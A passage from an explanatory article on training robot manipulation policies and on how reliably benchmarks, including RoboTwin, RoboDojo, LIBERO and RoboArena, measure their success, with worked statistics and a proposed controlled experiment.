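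Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, from November 2025, gets this judgement from a second network, which learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. The training method, called RECAP, uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections that people make by taking over when an attempt goes wrong. In simplified form, let $d(o)$ be the estimated number of time steps left when the robot sees $o$. The value of a chunk of $H$ actions is then

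$$\text{advantage}_t = d(o_t) - \big[H + d(o_{t+H})\big]$$

Suppose the estimate is 300 steps remaining, and after 50 more steps it is 220. The chunk's advantage is 300 − (50 + 220) = 30, so the robot progressed faster than expected. If it instead drops the cup and the estimate rises to 340, the advantage is 300 − (50 + 340) = −90.

RECAP then labels each action good or bad according to its advantage and adds the label to the policy's instruction. The policy trains on all the data, including the failures, and learns both good and bad actions. When the robot runs, the instruction always includes the "good" label. This lets engineers keep the flow-matching training they already use for demonstrations. Physical Intelligence tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, and reported that it cut failures by roughly half or more on the hardest tasks and more than doubled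 successes per hour.

π\*0.6 still needed people to take over during attempts, which is a form of teleoperation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, tried to remove that work as well. Their group, led from ETH Zurich, pre-trained three networks on human video: a policy, a value network that estimates progress towards success, and a dynamics network that predicts how the scene will change after a given movement. The researchers then adapted the value and dynamics networks to the robot using its own successes and failures.

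When an attempt fails, the method goes back to a moment when the robot could still have recovered and generates several possible movements. The dynamics network predicts the result of each movement, and the value network scores those results. The policy then trains on the highest-scoring movement as if a person had demonstrated that correction. For example, a robot that has nudged a sponge out of reach can learn a better approach without anyone demonstrating it.

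Average success rose from 40% to 81% across seven tasks on a Stretch mobile robot and a fixed Franka arm. The tasks included opening a rice cooker, taking a drink from a microwave and putting socks in a drawer. On five of the tasks, the researchers compared several ways of learning from the robot's attempts.

| Method | Starting from human-video pre-training | Starting from π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 41.3% | 62.7% |
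| RECAP, without human corrections | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Corrections chosen by the learned networks | 85.3% | 88.0% |

All the scores are multiples of one seventy-fifth, which fits 15 attempts at each of five tasks. If so, the bottom row's lead over RECAP is too large to be chance. But the researchers ran RECAP without human corrections, one of its three sources of data, so the comparison doesn't show how the full π\*0.6 method would have done. Rise, which they also ran without corrections, reached 76.0%, close enough to 85.3% that chance could explain the difference. The gap between 85.3% and 88.0% is only two attempts, so after practice a policy that began with human video did about as well as one that began with Physical Intelligence's robot data.

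Practice therefore replaces demonstrations of how to recover, which are among the hardest to collect, but the robot still needs the first demonstrations. The policies in the table already succeeded in 41% and 63% of attempts before they practised, and a value network learns little from a robot that never gets near success. A person or a machine also has to judge whether each attempt worked, put the objects back, and keep the robot from breaking things. The ETH Zurich method can also only repair failures that the robot could have recovered from, and only as well as its dynamics network predicts the outcome. For example, it would fail if a wet glass slipped for reasons no camera can see.

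### What the labels buy

In HumanWAM-Goal's simulated results, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task taught the robot many tasks that it could not do before and made it more consistent at the ones it could. Before fine-tuning, the version with the most human data succeeded in at least 2% of attempts on 22 of the 50 RoboTwin tasks, and in almost none on the other 28. After fine-tuning, its average success rate was about 89% in plain scenes. Even with perfect scores on the 22 tasks, it would have needed to average at least 80% on the other 28 to reach that figure.

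Human video again helped mainly when the surroundings changed. With 50 demonstrations per task, adding 45,938 hours of human video raised success in randomized scenes from 70.80% to 74.36% but left success in plain scenes unchanged.

Reliability gets harder as a job gets longer. If a job has $n$ steps, the robot completes each with probability $p$, and a failed step ruins the whole job, then

$$P(\text{whole job}) = p^{\,n}$$

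A robot that gets each of 13 steps right 95% of the time finishes the job in 51% of attempts. To finish 90% of the time, it must get each step right 99.2% of the time. Robots that notice a missed grasp and try again can finish more often, which is one reason recoveries are valuable training data.

None of the fine-tuning results above reached 99%, but Dyna's older model, DYNA-1, did on the narrow job of folding napkins. According to RoboticsTomorrow, it succeeded 99.4% of the time without human intervention, or about one failure in 170 attempts. It worked at 60% of a person's speed and could run for more than 24 hours. Dyna credits a reward model, a network that scores the robot's actions, which let the robot find ways to recover from errors and produce good training data for itself. The company hasn't shown how many demonstrations the same reliability would have taken without this self-generated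 data, so outsiders can't easily measure how much the method helped.

A robot can succeed in almost every attempt and still do poor work. In a comparison by Dyna Robotics, DYNA-1 and DYNA-2 both succeeded in 99.9% of attempts, but DYNA-2 met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. Since DYNA-2's pass rate can't exceed 100%, DYNA-1's was at most about 65%. At a site where neither model had been fine-tuned, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's. Dyna says it matched the training data and the number of training steps, so the gain probably came from the new model and its pre-training, although the company ran the tests itself.

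## Whether the tests can tell the views apart

EgoScale, HumanScale and DYNA-2 all report how far their models' predictions were from recorded movements. Computing this error doesn't require a robot, whereas someone has to watch every real attempt and reset the scene afterwards. But the dispute is about what robots can do, so prediction error is useful only if it predicts whether robots succeed.

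### Prediction error and success

Zheng and colleagues report that the error of their EgoScale models on human video strongly correlates with robot performance. Their near-perfect curve relates that error to hours of video, not to robot performance. The robot evidence comes from five models, whose error fell and whose scores rose as the hours increased. Anything else that changes steadily with hours would match the scores just as well.

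In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) checked for this problem. He trained two small policies from scratch, ACT and Diffusion Policy, and fine-tuned two VLAs, SmolVLA and π0.5, on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm putting a ball in a basket. He then compared the errors of 82 trained models on unseen demonstrations with the results of 930 real attempts. For each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, but the number of demonstrations predicted success about as well. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict success.

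Across different kinds of policy, lower error went with less success. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, mostly because the arm never left its resting position. Recordings can't reveal this failure, because the person demonstrating always moved. Part of the reversal arises because most of the policies' errors cover different lengths of movement. SmolVLA and π0.5, however, predict the same length. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but they succeeded 38% and 73% of the time. These results come from one task on one robot, under dimmer light than in the demonstrations, so the exact figures may not carry over.

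A broader simulated test was more encouraging. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models on 49 tasks and found a rank correlation of −0.61 between error and success, where −1 would be perfect. When only the amount of training data varied, however, the correlation was +0.90, and choosing the model with the lowest error lost 9 points of success. EgoScale, HumanScale and DYNA-2 also varied the amount of data, but they varied human video, whereas Huang's group varied robot demonstrations.

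Huang and colleagues blame the long stretches in which the gripper is only travelling. Many paths are equally good there, so a large error does no harm, whereas a small error while grasping makes the attempt fail. When they counted only the critical moments and allowed for small differences in timing, the overall correlation improved to −0.87. For tasks absent from the training data it was weaker, at −0.69.

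Errors also accumulate on a robot but not on a recording. A model tested on a recording always receives the demonstrator's next image, however wrong its last answer was, whereas a robot receives the image that its own last movement produced. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ decisions. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and every later decision is wrong too. Decision $t$ is then right only if the policy has made no mistake up to that point, and the expected number of wrong decisions is

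$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

On the recording, the expected number of wrong decisions is only $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon$ = 1% and $T$ = 100, the policy makes 1 wrong decision on the recording and 37 on the robot. A policy that has the same error on the recording but recovers from its mistakes would make close to 1 on the robot.

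Prediction error is therefore a reasonable way to decide when to stop training one model, but a poor way to choose between different kinds of model. Dyna's case for unlabelled video rests on prediction errors alone, so it is weaker than ZimaBlue's.

### How many attempts are enough

Counting finished tasks has its own problem, which is chance. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, the usual 95% interval for its true success rate is

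$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 10$ and $z = 1.96$, which gives 49% to 94%. The result is compatible with a policy that fails half the time and with one that almost always works.

To separate two policies with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

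attempts. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True success rates | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 59 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 |
| 70% and 75% | about 1,250 |

At three minutes per attempt, distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one takes about 29 hours of robot time. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* gave each model 80 attempts and *LAPT-Scale* gave each 60, which is enough to detect gaps of about 20 percentage points but not 10.

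Running more attempts with one trained network doesn't show how much the result depends on the random seed used in training. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the seed, and gave each network ten attempts. The arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them. If a comparison trains only one network per data source, a difference caused by the seed can look like an effect of the data. Zheng and colleagues trained two networks per method for their main robot tests, which is still too few to show how much results vary between training runs.

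### RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo

Simulators make it practical to run thousands of attempts, but that leaves open what the scores measure. HumanWAM-Vanilla scored 92.08% on RoboTwin 2.0 but only 14.17% on RoboDojo. Ma and colleagues measured 68.88% with RoboTwin's scenes randomized.

The 92.08% measures how well the policy repeats 50 practised tasks in the settings where it practised them. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to be harder. It divides its 42 tasks into five groups and averages the groups equally. Half of the attempts in the generalization group take place in altered scenes with up to 25 distracting objects, compared with at most 10 in RoboTwin. The precision group includes pushing tubes into narrow holes. In one memory task, the robot has to pick out a match for an object that a conveyor belt has carried away. The long-horizon tasks require many steps in order.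 The training data has 100 demonstrations for each of the 34 tasks in these four groups and none for the eight "open" tasks, which reuse familiar skills for new goals. Expert human operators average 76%, so the tasks are possible but not easy.

RoboTwin's familiar scenes are the worse place to compare the views. Human video and web data mostly left performance on familiar tasks unchanged, and scores are already above 90%, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

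HumanWAM-Goal, from the same group, holds the record on RoboTwin, with best reported scores of 92.70% in familiar scenes and 84.60% in randomized ones, an average of 88.65%. Scores from other papers are comparable only if the training data match. Yuan and colleagues' world-action model had reached 91.8% when its training included randomized demonstrations. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, list it at 1.9% in randomized scenes when it is trained only on plain demonstrations. On the same test, π0.5 scores 46.0%, and a general vision-language model with no robot training scores 73.6% with one demonstration in its prompt.

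Scores on RoboDojo have risen quickly. The December ranking leaves out the open tasks, on which trained policies score close to zero, so the last column shows the earlier results recalculated without those tasks.

| Date in 2026 | Best trained policy | All five groups | Without the open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| 9 October | VPP2, a world-action model | 32.3% | 39.3% |
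| 1 December | A VLA | not given | 43.4% |
| For comparison | Expert human operators | 76.0% | 75.1% |

*An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reported a leading score of 23.6% on 15 September. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the October scores, and *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) lists those for December, when the best world-action model scored 40.9%, only 2.5 points behind the best VLA. Even a reliable ranking wouldn't show which kind of pre-training works better, because the systems are so different.

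The ten highest December entries all use language-model agents. HexaFuture's HexaShell leads with 87.52%, above the human operators. But when RoboDojo's organizers checked the code of their top agent entries, they found prompts with solution guides for particular tasks, fixed target coordinates and the scoring program's tolerances. According to *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), the organizers published rules on 14 November and no longer rank entries that break them, though they still list them.

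The simulator also pauses while a model computes. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* reports that agents on RoboDojo averaged 55 minutes of computing for 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that the standard RoboTwin test pauses too. Pausing favours any slow policy, including world-action models that generate video before they act, so generating video can look more useful in a simulator than it would be on a moving robot.

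### Moving the objects

Benchmarks can also reward memorisation. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) examined LIBERO, on which many policies score above 95%. In 6 of the 10 tasks in one LIBERO suite, the object the robot must pick up is in the same place in all 50 standard starting states, within a millimetre of its position in the training demonstrations.

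The researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 cm and kept only placements where a separate model still succeeded at least 75% of the time. In the standard states, X-VLA scored 97.8% and π0.5 scored 98.2%. With the object moved, X-VLA fell to 22.1% and π0.5 to 89.5%.

Further fine-tuning can cause the same loss without lowering the usual score. On one task, π0.5 still succeeded 100% of the time in the standard states, but its success rate with moved objects fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Two pre-training recipes could therefore produce policies that score the same on an ordinary benchmark but handle very different ranges of conditions. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could also erase that difference before anyone tests for it.

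Software settings also affect scores. The π0.5 result above comes from a version that carried out ten actions before taking a new observation. At its default of fifty, the same network scored 40.2% with moved objects. LIBERO-Plus, which alters LIBERO's scenes to test robustness, can measure the wrong thing because it adds strings of settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to about 85% of its instructions. Removing these strings raised one version of SmolVLA from 7.3% to 59.0% on one set of tasks, but eight of the ten models tested changed by 8.2 points at most.

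### Real robots and outside evaluators

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) uses no fixed scenes. Evaluators at seven academic institutions ran more than 600 real-world attempts on the DROID robot, comparing seven policies in pairs. The evaluators choose the tasks and places, so developers can't tune a policy to them. The method ranks policies but doesn't measure their success rates. It covers only one kind of arm with a gripper, so it can't test the claim that human video helps most on robots with human-like hands.

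NVIDIA says that policies rank on its simulated RoboLab much as they do on RoboArena. Other simulators may not agree as well with real robots. RoboDojo has a separate set of 18 tasks on three real two-armed robots, and in July its organizers used them to test ten of the policies they had tested in simulation. The two sets of average scores have a rank correlation of about 0.58. InternVLA-A1 came second on the real robots and 17th of 30 in simulation. The two tests use different tasks, so perfect agreement was unlikely, but a simulated score can't replace a real one.

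RoboDojo's real-robot tests have useful safeguards. Three people score every video without knowing which policy produced it, and no company takes part in the official evaluation. But each policy gets only 180 attempts. In July, π0.5 led with 23 successes and InternVLA-A1 had 13, a gap that chance could explain. People steering the same robots succeeded every time. *SLA* (2026) has since reported a 38.3% success rate on the first of the three robots, where π0.5 had 13.3%, but the 38.3% comes from SLA's own developers.

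### What would settle the dispute

A company that tests its own robot chooses the tasks, the competing policies and the moment to stop, and these choices can inflate the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose engineers train ten versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 70%, and give each version 20 attempts. On average, the best of the ten will score 85%. If they publish that version's score and test the older policy only once, they will report a gain that doesn't exist.

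Comparisons with competing policies are also a problem, because developers know how to get the best from their own model and have less reason to do so for a rival's. DreamZero's large lead over VLAs, for example, disappeared when ZimaBlue's developers ran the test. Both results may be honest, but if a company doesn't release its model, outsiders can't find out why the results differ or separate the effect of its data from that of its network or computing budget.

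The Toyota study comes closest to a fair comparison so far because it uses a single network design. Lin and colleagues also corrected their statistics for the number of comparisons, keeping the chance of even one false difference at 5%. But they scored their own policies and left out hand labels and video prediction.

A minimum experiment would pre-train four copies of one network that can learn from every source, such as a world-action model. The first would get recordings from other robots, the second human video with hand labels, the third the same video without the labels, and the fourth no extra data. The first three would get equal hours of data and equal computing, and the robot recordings would have to come from about as many places as the video. All four would then be fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, with several random seeds. This would also add the version pre-trained on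 robots that HumanScale's real-robot trials lacked. Testing the case for web images and text would need a second set of runs that starts from a vision-language model.

Evaluators outside the project would choose the tasks, including some in new places, and run every version on real robots without knowing which was which. Comparing each pair of the four versions takes six comparisons, and correcting for them raises the number of attempts needed to distinguish a 70% success rate from 80% to about 450 per version. That is 1,800 attempts, or 90 hours at three minutes each. Lin and colleagues ran more real attempts than that, so the robot time is feasible.

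Pre-training is the expensive part. Zheng and colleagues used 256 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors for the first stage of EgoScale, which few universities could match. A company could pre-train the four versions, release them and leave the fine-tuning and scoring to others. RoboDojo already runs submitted policies on its real robots by remote connection, but it would need to give each version two and a half times as many attempts as it usually does.
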